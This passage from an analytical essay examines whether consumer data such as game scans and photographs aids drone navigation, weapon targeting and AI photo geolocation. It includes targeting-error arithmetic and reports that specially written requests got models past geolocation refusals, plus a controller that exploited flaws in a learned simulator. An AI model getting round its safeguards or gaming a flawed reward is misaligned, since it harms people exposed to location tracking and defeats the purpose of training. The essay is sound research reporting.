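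Delian Alliance Industries reports that drones carrying its Osiris module flew more than 3,000 kilometres in Ukraine, at heights between 70 and 2,000 metres, with an average error of under 20 metres compared with civilian GPS (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Tests Tomahawk Style Drone Navigation Module Across 3000 Kilometers*, 2026). That is much less precise than Niantic Spatial's service at a scanned statue, but good enough to keep a drone on its route. Delian says Osiris does not need a paid imagery subscription.

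The cameras on all these drones point down, so they need reference images taken from above, which pedestrians cannot supply. Evidence from captured Russian drones suggests that consumer technology has contributed more hardware than data. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, counted 705 components that can support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics.

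Bondar reports, however, that Russia's most successful military AI comes from companies that also serve civilian customers, partly because civilian work gives them larger and more varied data. This is a good general reason to expect civilian data to help armies, but the finding covers many kinds of AI and is not specific to street images.

### Other ways to navigate without GPS

An army can also try to improve inertial guidance until it needs fewer corrections. The difficulty is that its errors grow with the square of time. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the estimated position after t seconds is wrong by:

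error = ½ b t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. The newest Geran-5 cruises at about 450 kilometres an hour, or 7.5 kilometres a minute, so one good camera match every 7.5 kilometres would keep this error below 20 metres, as long as each match also corrected the drone's estimate of its speed. This is why a few checkpoints are enough, and why the drone can cross a lake where its camera has nothing to match.

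Gyroscopes that use light in optical fibre drift so little that submarines can navigate with them for weeks or months, but they are too large and expensive for single-use drones. The Californian company Anello Photonics puts a similar device on a silicon chip (Burgess, 2026, *ANELLO Photonics Miniaturizes Navigation Systems for Unmanned Systems*). Two start-ups are fitting small wheeled robots with inertial equipment that works without GPS (Tucker, 2026, *Can inertial navigation make ground-robot swarms real?*). Niantic Spatial's ground-level positioning would otherwise be most useful for robots like these.

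Cruder solutions are also in use. Russia has fitted Molniya drones with a civilian compass and a camera that reads it (Chang, 2026, *Russia adopts low-cost navigation workaround for Molniya attack drones*). A compass keeps a drone pointing the right way but cannot detect when the wind has pushed it sideways. Other drones trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which jammers cannot block. These drones make up a substantial and growing share of attack drones, according to Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war*. Their pilots steer by the camera picture, so they do not need coordinates.

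Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would require a map made from many magnetic measurements. Ukrainian intelligence has found an American magnetic sensor on the Geran-4, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua, but for now the sensor only helps correct gyroscope drift.

### What a pedestrian's view adds

At street level, player scans have an advantage over satellite images because they show walls in far more detail. A satellite image taken from directly overhead shows no walls. In one taken 10 degrees from vertical, a wall 10 metres high covers only 10 × tan 10° ≈ 1.8 metres, or six pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. In a photo taken 10 metres away by a phone with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the same wall is 1,000 pixels high. Satellite images are therefore of very little use to a soldier's headset that has to recognise a doorway.

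An army can also film streets itself, by driving cameras through any town it holds or by flying drones low enough to record walls. Player scans would be hardest to replace in a city that an army has to enter for the first time.

Consumer scans also cover very little ground. If each of the million or so places active in Niantic's positioning service in 2024 allowed precise positioning anywhere within 50 metres, a generous assumption, they would together cover about 7,900 square kilometres, roughly one part in 13,000 of the area in Vantor's terrain data. Even all 10 million scanned places would cover only one part in 1,300. Players also filmed murals and fountains, which are seldom near trenches or ammunition dumps. When fighting reaches a scanned place, shelling may change it so much that old scans no longer match.

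Coverage would matter far less if the model could apply what it learned in scanned places to all other places, as McClendon plans. He told Gioino that the company trains on "very concentrated places" so that its models can later work from "bad" data.

A standard way to train a model to locate poor pictures starts with places that have many sharp pictures with known camera poses. The trainers blur some of the pictures, or withhold most of them, and have the model estimate the camera's pose from what remains. They then compare the estimate with the true pose and adjust the model to reduce the error. After enough training, the model might locate a grainy picture in a town where nobody ever played. Player scans suit this method because people filmed the same places repeatedly, in different weather and over several years. McClendon has not said whether the company trains its models this way.

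Published research supports this only in part. MicKey, a Niantic network that works from two photographs, worked in places outside its training data, but it learned from only 460 places, so its results are weak evidence of what millions more would add. Most of ACE-G's gain in a difficult apartment came from a general-purpose image network. In April 2026, the commercial service still needed an existing scan for its most precise positions.

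### The test with Vantor

In his account of the early tests at the London conference, Tory Smith reported errors of roughly 1.5 metres in many scenarios and "up to a 70% reduction in error", according to the version that Niantic Spatial published.

The 70% and 1.5-metre figures are probably the same result. Smith had just said that GPS is typically accurate to about five metres in good conditions, and 70% less than that is 1.5 metres. If that was his comparison, the test measured the joint system against a working GPS receiver. A commander whose GPS is jammed would want to know how the joint system compares with inertial guidance, or with Raptor alone.

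The test combined Niantic Spatial's visual positioning with Vantor's terrain data and Raptor software. Niantic Spatial has not reported a run without its visual positioning, or one using a model trained without player scans, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from those scans. Smith also did not say whether the tests took place in locations that people had scanned.

Vantor's earlier figures make Smith's 1.5 metres harder to interpret. In June 2025, before the partnership, Vantor (2025) said that Raptor could extract the coordinates of a target on the ground to within 1 metre. The company now usually says 3 metres, and it says that 90% of its terrain points lie within 3 metres of their true position. If those errors scatter evenly in every direction and follow a bell curve, half the points lie within about 1.8 metres. So if Smith's figure refers to the coordinates of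 things on the ground, Vantor's data might account for almost all of that accuracy. If it refers to a drone's own position, it is a large improvement on the 7 metres Vantor gives for Raptor. If it refers to the position of a soldier on foot, Raptor is the wrong comparison because it works from the air.

### From a position to a target

Armies also want the coordinates of things they can see. Suppose a soldier or a drone is at a position (x, y), with x measured towards the east and y towards the north. A laser rangefinder gives the distance d to a vehicle, and the camera's direction gives its bearing θ, measured clockwise from north. The vehicle is then at:

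x′ = x + d sin θ

y′ = y + d cos θ

If an observer measures a vehicle at 1,000 metres on a bearing of 30 degrees, its calculated position is 500 metres east and 866 metres north of the observer. If the true bearing is 31 degrees, the vehicle is 515 metres east and 857 metres north, about 17 metres from the calculated position. The position error caused by a wrong bearing grows in proportion to the distance, while an error in the observer's own position shifts the result by the same amount at any distance.

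| Distance to the object | Bearing wrong by 0.1° | Bearing wrong by 1° | Bearing wrong by 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.2 m | 1.7 m | 8.7 m |
| 500 m | 0.9 m | 8.7 m | 44 m |
| 1,000 m | 1.7 m | 17 m | 87 m |
| 3,000 m | 5.2 m | 52 m | 262 m |

Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. A bearing error of 1 degree amounts to about 17.5 metres at a distance of 1,000 metres. With a position error of 5 metres and a distance error of 2 metres, the total is √(5² + 2² + 17.5²), or about 18.3 metres. Cutting the position error to 1.5 metres, as in Smith's test, lowers the total only to 17.6 metres. If the bearing error also falls to 0.1 degrees, the total drops to about 3 metres.

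For distant targets, a camera match is most useful because it gives direction, which an ordinary GPS receiver cannot do while standing still. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel corresponds to about 0.06 degrees, or 1 metre at a distance of 1,000 metres. Smith's figures cover position but not orientation, which matters more for locating distant targets. MicKey's typical published error of 26 degrees would misplace a vehicle 100 metres away by more than 40 metres.

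A drone without a rangefinder also has to calculate the horizontal distance to an object from its own height and the camera's downward angle. At a height of 500 metres, with the camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizon, the object is 866 metres away, and a one-degree error in the angle shifts its calculated position by about 35 metres. At 10 degrees below the horizon, the object is 2.8 kilometres away and the same error shifts its calculated position by about 290 metres.

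Raptor avoids much of this by matching the picture to the terrain. The software lines up the roads and slopes around the vehicle with the same features in the 3D model, and an analyst reads the vehicle's coordinates off the model. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and orientation matter less because the match corrects them where the camera is looking. Vantor (2026) announced in May that BAE Systems, a British arms company, would build this function into its intelligence software. Vantor said analysts suffer from "targeting paralysis" when they have good pictures from cheap drones but cannot trust the locations attached to them. It said the corrected video gives ground coordinates accurate to under 3 metres, which it called "weapon-quality".

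Systems that turn drone video into coordinates for a weapon are thus already on sale, with Vantor's own satellite-derived terrain data as the reference. Player scans could help a soldier in a street mark a window across a square. Terrain data help little at street level, and at 100 metres even a one-degree bearing error would shift the marked position by less than 2 metres.

### Changes, objects and rehearsal

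To find out whether a truck has arrived overnight, an analyst compares two images of the same place. Armies have worked on automating this comparison for decades. Control Data Corporation built a system to detect changes in the US Air Force's radar images under a contract from the 1970s. In a later military project, Vexcel said the two main technical difficulties were the precise alignment of images and the detection and analysis of changes.

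Two images must be closely aligned to show reliably what has changed between them. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a building 20 metres square is about 67 pixels wide. If one image is shifted by a single pixel, about 134 pixels along two of the building's edges falsely appear to have changed, which is more than the roughly 90 pixels a parked car covers. Software that can locate a camera accurately therefore also helps detect changes.

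Player scans could help to train such software, because repeated visits to one statue show which differences come from the weather or the season. They are nearly useless for tracking changes in a war, because a video from 2023 does not show where a truck parked this morning. The targeting cycle is also now much faster, both in Ukraine and in American units, according to Will Cocos in Federal News Network's *Behind effective drone warfare, a living globe of geospatial data* (2026).

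Software that recognises military vehicles has to be trained on images of them, and player scans contain little that would help, apart from the occasional tank displayed as a monument. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software is trained on the appearance of military equipment and uses shape, surface texture and heat to tell real vehicles from decoys. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian soldiers have responded by painting vehicles with zebra stripes, which experts say should confuse software trained on ordinary camouflage. Russia's V2U drone appears to choose its own targets. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured examples found no equipment for an operator to control it, and Bondar writes that Russia has continued to deploy it despite civilian casualties.

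Phone videos of strikes may be more useful to an attacker. Beskrestnov has asked Ukrainians not to post them because they help the Russians check how well the Gerans' software recognises targets, h.ua reports. A strike video shows the developers where the drone hit and what stood nearby, which they cannot learn from the destroyed drone. His warning is plausible, though h.ua gives no example of a Russian developer using such a video. People post these videos publicly, so no agreement between a game company and its players would affect their use.

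Ground-level pictures should matter most for rehearsing an attack in a 3D copy of a place. Satellite terrain shows a building's height and the street's width, but soldiers entering the building need to know where the doors are. Players rarely filmed the buildings that soldiers would want to enter, and a neural map made for positioning cannot produce a detailed view without images of the place. An army would do better to film the building with a small drone and turn the video into a model. Niantic Spatial offers the US Army software for 3D reconstruction, so its methods may be more useful here than the players' videos.

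Training on player scans might still teach that software to fill in the sides of a building that nobody filmed. Plausible guesses are good enough for a game, but an invented door in a military rehearsal could get somebody killed, so soldiers would have to know which parts the software had filled in.

### Training with and without the scans

Researchers could measure how much the player scans contribute to Niantic Spatial's model by training it twice, once with the scans and once without, and comparing the two versions in places that neither was trained on. This test, called an ablation, would keep the network, computing power and all other data the same.

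A fairer test than deleting the scans would replace them with data an army could buy or collect, such as commercial street photographs or video from its own vehicles, since almost any model gets worse with less data. The difference in performance between the two models would then be the scans' marginal contribution. Further versions with 1% and 10% of the scans would show whether the benefit levels off after a few hundred places, as MicKey's results suggest it might, or keeps growing up to the full collection.

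If the test used only unscanned streets in cities full of scans, both models might do well because the architecture was familiar. It should also include whole cities and villages without any scans, places damaged by fighting, and pictures taken at night. The company should report results separately for a person on foot, a ground robot and a drone. It should give errors in position and orientation, along with the share of images for which the model gave no usable answer, because an average error over the successful images would leave out the failures.

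It would not need an enormous number of places. Suppose the gap between the two models' errors varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the company wants to detect an average gap of half a metre. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of places is:

n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 125

That is about as many as the 130 places used to test MicKey. Training would cost far more than testing because the company would have to train a large model several times.

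It is unclear whether anyone can still run the full experiment, which would train a shared model with and without the player scans. Kotaku reported that Niantic Spatial owns the original scans, but according to PC Gamer the company says it no longer has access to scanning data now that Scopely owns the game. The company may mean only that it receives no new scans. Outside researchers could try a smaller version with the scans that Niantic released, though a small effect there would not rule out a larger one with millions of scans. The US Army is in a better position than any player to ask for the full comparison. It also has a practical reason to ask, because before buying the system it needs to know whether the system works in towns where nobody played the game.

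## How well models locate people from their photographs

Image geolocation uses what a consumer photograph shows to infer where it was taken, and therefore where the photographer was. Unlike visual positioning, it searches the whole world, needs no earlier scan of the place, and usually gives a rougher answer. It also works on a holiday picture posted years ago.

### From map cells to visible clues

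One method, used by Google's PlaNet in 2016, divides the Earth's surface into cells and trains a network to choose the cell where a photograph was taken. The answer is the middle of the chosen cell, so large cells limit its precision. If a cell is 50 kilometres square and people take photographs evenly across it, only about one in 800 (π × 1² / 50²) is taken within a kilometre of the middle. Designers therefore use smaller cells where there are more photographs, as in cities. According to a comparison in *GeoMetric* (2026), PlaNet placed 8.4% of the photographs in a standard test set within 1 kilometre of where they were taken and 24.5% within 25 kilometres. TransLocator, a later model of the same type, reached 19.9% and 48.1%.

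Another method matches the picture against images or places with known coordinates. In 2008 the researchers James Hays and Alexei Efros built IM2GPS, which looked for similar scenes among 6 million located photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as slides from Georgia Tech recount. A newer system, GeoCLIP, compares the picture with coordinates directly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, explain that one network turns the picture into a list of numbers, v, and another turns a latitude and longitude into a list of the same length, l. Training on 4.72 million located photographs makes the two lists similar when picture and place belong together. The measure of similarity is:

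s = (v · l) / (‖v‖ ‖l‖)

The value s is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The system calculates s for a large set of stored coordinates and returns the one with the highest value, so its answer can be no closer to the true location than the nearest stored point. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports that GeoCLIP placed 24.52% of images in the PAVED test set within 25 kilometres but only 2.58% within 500 metres. Three other specialised models did worse at 500 metres.

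Matching is still improving. *Pinpoint* (2026) presents a system that draws candidates from several sources and re-ranks them. On OSV-5M, a test made of street-level images, it beat the previous best system by 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points at naming the right country, region and city. The test's original baseline named the right city for only 5.9% of images.

General-purpose models that accept pictures, such as Gemini and GPT, can reason from visible clues, as good players do in GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the locations of Google Street View scenes. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, a planning student and expert player, located a road from a picture. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or Galicia,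 the Spanish region just north of it. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. If four independent clues each fit one town in 20, only one town in 160,000 fits all four. Real clues overlap, so they narrow the location less than this, but a model can also search the web to check a guess.

Consumers supply much of the material for all three methods. Flickr users attached coordinates to millions of their photographs, which researchers use to train and test models. *GeoChain* (Yerramilli, Pande and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 1.46 million street pictures that people uploaded to Mapillary. Google's own cars took most Street View images, but players of geolocation games add guesses about where they were taken. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) turns recorded games into a dataset called GeoComp, in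 which the players' guesses show how hard each scene is to locate. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GeoComp's difficulty scores to choose 500 of its 810 test images. It takes the other 310 from videos on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in which people explain how they located a picture.

None of these projects relies on Pokémon Go scans. The makers of general-purpose models rarely publish their training sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much a model's ability to locate photographs depends on data from any one website.

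### A test on 525 ordinary photographs

Many older test sets are full of landmarks, so they are a poor guide to how much an everyday picture reveals about where it was taken. In *Not Where You Think* (October 2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues tried to correct this with 525 outdoor photographs from around the world. About three fifths came from two Flickr-based test sets, and the rest came from Mapillary, a Californian collection called DoxBench, and eight members of the research group. The researchers discarded pictures that software rated as landmark-like, then looked through the remainder and removed any with famous sights or details that directly revealed the location. They kept pictures with ordinary shop signs. The final set included 150 residential scenes and 95 that centred on people.

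Each model received only the picture, without a caption, user name or date, but could search the web. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photographs (135) within 1 kilometre of the true location and 58.48% within 25 kilometres. GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% within 1 kilometre and 48.38% within 25 kilometres. Gemini's median error was 9.24 kilometres, but its average error was 521 kilometres because a few guesses were in the wrong country or on the wrong continent.

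Much of the precision came from the researchers' procedure, in which the model lists clues before it guesses and then narrows the area in steps. When they asked GPT-5-mini for the location without this procedure, it placed 7.62% of photographs within 1 kilometre of the correct location, or 11.05% with web search. The procedure helped less at 25 kilometres, where it raised the share from 39.24% to 48.38%. An untrained person with a chatbot may therefore find the right city nearly as often as an expert, but the right neighbourhood less often.

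Shi and colleagues report a cost of 17.3 cents per photograph with Gemini-3-Flash and 11.7 cents with GPT-5-mini. Dividing their total bills by 525 gives slightly more, 18.2 and 12.3 cents. Searching a public profile with 200 pictures would cost less than $40.

The researchers also examined which clues the models mentioned. Among the pictures that Gemini placed within 1 kilometre, signs came up in 69.2%, small street fittings in 65.7% and building style in 55.9%. For rougher locations, the models relied on landscape, plants and climate. In one example, the model read the names of two shops and part of a third, identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas, and described the view as one from an upper floor of a particular apartment building. Somebody who photographs Christmas lights from a window could reveal their home this way. The percentages are weaker evidence than the example because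 they leave out the pictures that the model misplaced. If signs came up just as often in those, they may matter less than 69.2% suggests.

Gemini missed by more than 1 kilometre on three quarters of the photographs, and GPT-5-mini on more than four fifths. Even a guess within 1 kilometre leaves an area of 3.1 square kilometres to search, which can hold 30,000 people in a dense city but might hold only one farm along a country road.

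A stalker usually has more than one picture, though. If each photograph has a 25.71% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit among ten pictures taken near the same home is:

1 − (1 − 0.2571)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

An estimate that treats each photograph as an independent chance to locate someone is too high for most people, because ten pictures of one street share the same clues and tend to succeed or fail together. Several pictures can still help an attacker judge which guesses to believe, because correct guesses cluster around one spot while wrong ones tend to scatter.

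Captions also help models locate people. In a separate test on old Twitter posts, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six models a week of each user's text alone. For 135 of the 1,697 users (8%), at least one model guessed a location within 1 kilometre of the user's presumed home. Most of those 135 users had mentioned something like a college hall or a street name, and Anthropic attributed 23 of the correct guesses to luck.

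### Newer models and other tests

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini are small, cheap models. Anthropic reported on larger ones in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), which also includes the Twitter test. It tested them on 6,000 Flickr photographs with known locations, without search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
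|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic's pictures were not filtered for landmarks as Shi's were, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to rank the models against each other. But web search and a careful procedure more than doubled GPT-5-mini's precise hits. The larger models reached about 23% without either, and would probably do considerably better with both.

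Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, matched Sonnet 5 on median error but placed many more pictures within 1 kilometre of where they were taken.

Anthropic considers the best models close to superhuman at locating outdoor photographs. The top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometres, about four times that of Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because those players could look around and move through Street View scenes. Many of the Flickr test photographs are old and public, so the models could have seen them during training. Anthropic got similar results with pictures from after the models' training period, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

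Scores borrowed from geography games can hide the difference between a city and a street. Shi and colleagues use a common version:

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the error in kilometres. A guess that misses by 1 kilometre earns 4,997 points, and one that misses by 25 kilometres earns 4,917. In Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, points also fall exponentially with distance. Such scores are fine for a game, but they give little weight to the difference between 1 and 25 kilometres, which matters a great deal to the victim of a stalker.

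Models also locate pictures from some parts of the world better than others. Qian and colleagues tested 13 models in 2025, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 56.32% on a mix of country, street and coordinate questions. Models scored 42.7% higher on pictures from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on those from Bilibili, mostly of China. The researchers treat this as regional bias, though the pictures from one site may have been harder to locate. Web search made GPT-4o 13.2% worse at choosing a country from pictures with few clues, but it helped models on average when there was more to look up.

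Models can also struggle with ordinary holiday scenes. GIJN reports that when Bellingcat tested models on a photograph of a seaside hotel with a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, most older models recognised the Netherlands but missed the town. GPT-5 Pro, which costs €200 a month, did no better than a cheaper OpenAI model on the five hardest pictures.

### Police, stalkers and armies

The best-documented commercial tool is GeoSpy, made by Graylark Technologies of Boston. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) reports that its founder, Daniel Heinen, built it as a side project with his twin brothers while he worked as an AI engineer at a defence company. Members of the public used it for months. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reported that some asked for help stalking particular women. Heinen pushed back, and Graylark closed public access after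 404 Media contacted him.

Police can still buy GeoSpy, Graylark's tool for geolocating photos. In October 2024 an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division asked Graylark for a single licence. *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*, a later 404 Media article based on internal emails, showed that the department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had both bought access. Miami-Dade wrote in an email that early testing showed promise for finding leads.

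404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that GeoSpy can sometimes identify an exact address, even from an indoor picture without windows. Shi and colleagues tested only outdoor photographs, so their results neither support nor weaken that claim. Heinen told Silverman that using a chatbot for this work was "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". He has a product to sell, and *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which general-purpose models beat specialised ones.

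A detective with a photograph of a missing child has a strong reason to try such a tool, provided that somebody checks the answer before officers act on it, but checking may be difficult. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) compared models with champion GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, on 500 scenes. The best commercial models rivalled the players at finding the location but gave worse explanations, often because they missed fine details in the picture. An officer who judges an answer by its explanation could therefore doubt a correct location or be convinced by a wrong one.

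heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* distinguishes the use of a photograph as evidence in a serious case from mass use to build a database of locations. The worry about mass use has some basis. 404 Media reports that Heinen shared a video showing how GeoSpy could be used against undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles. At less than 20 cents a picture with a general-purpose model, a police force could afford to search the photographs of a whole community.

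Anthropic similarly argues that people have often been safe from intelligence work because searching for them took too much skilled labour, even though the information was available. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who used Claude to profile and locate Uyghurs in Syria, including some with possible links to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Another account, apparently belonging to a commercial surveillance company, used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. Anthropic banned both. Anthropic does not say that either located people from photographs, so these cases are clearer evidence of demand for the ability than of its use.

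In the best-known stalking case, a man found a Japanese singer in 2019 without AI, by studying the reflections in her eyes in a selfie, and attacked her. Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that technology played a part in the stalking of 2.7 million Americans that year, but that covers all technology, from phone calls to trackers. The requests to GeoSpy show that would-be stalkers want automated help, though 404 Media did not report any resulting attack. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists gendered threats among the main risks and notes that most people don't know that widely available tools can locate their pictures.

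Soldiers have been giving away their positions in pictures for years. In 2015 General Hawk Carlisle of the US Air Force said that airmen had found an Islamic State headquarters through a fighter's social media post and bombed it within a day. In August 2022 a pro-Russian reporter published photographs of a Wagner mercenary group base in Popasna, in eastern Ukraine. One showed a street address, and Ukrainian forces struck the building days later. Human analysts found both sites. A model could search thousands of posts for similar slips, which adds to the risk Admiral Cooper described when he warned American troops about their phone pictures.

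Models would help much less with a picture of a trench. Anthropic says its tests resemble finding people in large cities more than locating a position on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time. Plants and terrain can narrow a picture to a region, but an artillery crew needs a location accurate to within metres.

### Refusals and edited photographs

Some chatbots decline to say where a picture was taken. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 29.03% of direct requests for coordinates and a larger share of indirect ones. When it or GPT-5 refused, the reply usually still described the clues that pointed to the location. Specially written requests got both models to answer every time, with an average error of about 20 kilometres. Even a model that refused every request would protect people only from its own users. Wu and colleagues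 point out that an attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, and Kimi K3's results show that a downloadable model can already be good enough.

Deleting the coordinates that a phone stores in a photo doesn't help against a model that uses the visible scene. False coordinates may not help either. In April 2025 the GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson gave OpenAI's o3 model a photo tagged with coordinates in suburban Bangkok. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the model replied that the scene looked Andean and the tag was probably wrong.

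Users can also write a visible notice forbidding geolocation on a photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the models decline to guess. It works only as long as the model complies, and anyone can crop the notice out.

Other defences alter the picture so that a model gets its location wrong. Wang and colleagues make changes that people hardly notice, so that a network like GeoCLIP represents the picture much like one from a different place. This cut the share of guesses within 1 kilometre of the true location to below 5% for all five commercial models they tested. Shi and colleagues doubt that such changes will keep working, because a pattern designed against today's models may have no effect on later ones.

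GeoShift is a system that edits the clues to where a photograph was taken. It chooses a false location with a similar climate, landscape and building density, then changes a few details to fit it. In a picture of a ship in San Diego, it replaced the ship's name and the American flag and altered the writing so that the scene appeared to be Sydney. It changed about three details per picture when Gemini-3-Flash planned the edits, and about four when the open model Qwen-3-VL did.

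| Attacker and distance | Original photographs | Edits planned by Qwen-3-VL | Edits planned by Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, within 1 km | 25.71% | 9.33% | 3.81% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, within 25 km | 58.48% | 25.71% | 12.00% |
| GPT-5-mini, within 1 km | 16.95% | 5.52% | 2.48% |
| GPT-5-mini, within 25 km | 48.38% | 18.10% | 9.14% |

Removing location clues worked far less well than suggesting a false location. It lowered GPT-5-mini's precise hits only from 16.95% to 10.86%, so blurring a street sign leaves most of the risk in place. A false location appears to work better because it gives the model a consistent wrong answer.

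GeoShift fails in two main ways. In 35% of the failures, the picture contained something too distinctive for small edits to hide. In the other 65%, the attacking model detected that the clues contradicted one another and ignored the edits. The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. When three guesses were allowed instead of one, and any correct guess counted as a success, the share of photographs located within 1 kilometre rose to 9.02% for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.14% for GPT-5-mini. The ordinary compression and resizing that websites apply to uploads did not weaken the protection.

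Wu and colleagues took a similar approach with GeoCloak and tested it against a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which named the right city for 51.3% of the original pictures and 13.8% of the edited ones. The protection also carried over to GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool. GeoCloak is slower and costs more than GeoShift, with a median of 8.3 minutes and 32 cents per picture at its strongest setting, compared with roughly a minute or less and up to 6.5 cents for GeoShift.

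GeoShift and GeoCloak both need the true location, and in their usual form they send the picture to an outside company. Even when Qwen planned GeoShift's edits on the researchers' own computers, a Google model carried them out. Wu and colleagues say that users or trusted organisations could avoid using an outside company by running GeoCloak entirely on their own machines. Both systems also falsify the picture, which may not matter for a selfie but means that a journalist or a witness to a crime could not publish it as evidence.

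Several pictures of the same place weaken the protection. If the software makes one picture of a garden appear to be from Oregon and the next from Belgium, an attacker who compares them can discard the edits. Shi and colleagues propose giving every picture from one place the same false location, but they have not tested this. The user also cannot edit pictures that other people post, so a friend who uploads an unedited photograph of the same garden may reveal the address.

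## Whether world models carry the same risks

Photographs and player scans carry risks because they show real places. A recording of somebody playing Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, shows an arena that doesn't exist, so it can't reveal where the player lives or guide a drone through a town. Companies train world models on such recordings, and on film of people doing housework or factory jobs, partly to control machines, so the worry with these models is mostly about what the machines learn to do.

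### Predicting the next frame

The American company Runway makes video generators. Its world model, described in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), produces video frame by frame while a user steers it with camera movements, sounds or robot commands.

The ideal training material is video with a record of what the person or robot in control did at each moment. The model receives the frames so far and the latest action, and it predicts the next frame. The trainers then adjust its parameters to reduce the difference between the prediction and the frame that really followed:

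error = ‖ xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ, aₜ) ‖²

Here xₜ is the frame at time t, aₜ is the action, k is the number of earlier frames the model can use, and f is the model. Suppose players turned left at a junction in half the recordings and right in the other half. Without the action, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blur of both turns, but a model given the action can show the correct one. Many current systems are diffusion models, which use a different method to get sharper pictures. The trainers add random noise to the true next frame, and the network learns to remove it using the earlier frames and the action.

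Most video on the internet comes without a record of actions such as button presses. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained the first version of Genie, its series of world models, on about 30,000 hours of gameplay videos from the internet. A separate network compared neighbouring frames and sorted the changes between them into eight codes, which turned out to work like buttons for moving a character. With this method, developers can train controllable models on ordinary video without asking anyone for their button presses.

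A world model generates new frames from its own earlier predictions, so mistakes can build up. Genie 3 does this 24 times a second and takes into account up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. If each frame had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of wrongly altering a building, the building would stay unaltered for a full minute (1,440 frames) only 24% of the time. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift in Genie 4, which came out in October 2026, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026).

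### Training a controller inside the model

A controller is the software that chooses a robot's or drone's movements. To train one inside a world model, developers give it a generated frame, let it choose an action, and have the world model generate the result. A scoring rule rewards progress, such as getting closer to a door without touching a wall. Over many attempts, the training adjusts the controller to raise its expected total score:

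J = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Each r is the score at one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later scores less weight. With γ = 0.99, a score 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Crashes in a world model do no damage, which is why the American company General Intuition calls its world model "the gym", according to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*.

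A controller can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned copy of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs, then moved it to the real game. At the copy's least random setting, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random moves, which lasted 210. It had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from throwing fireballs. A controller trained in a more random copy lasted 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

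Robotics researchers call this loss of performance the gap between simulation and reality. The gap affects the risk of misuse because an army cannot use a controller that works only in a simulator.

### Whose video the models learn from

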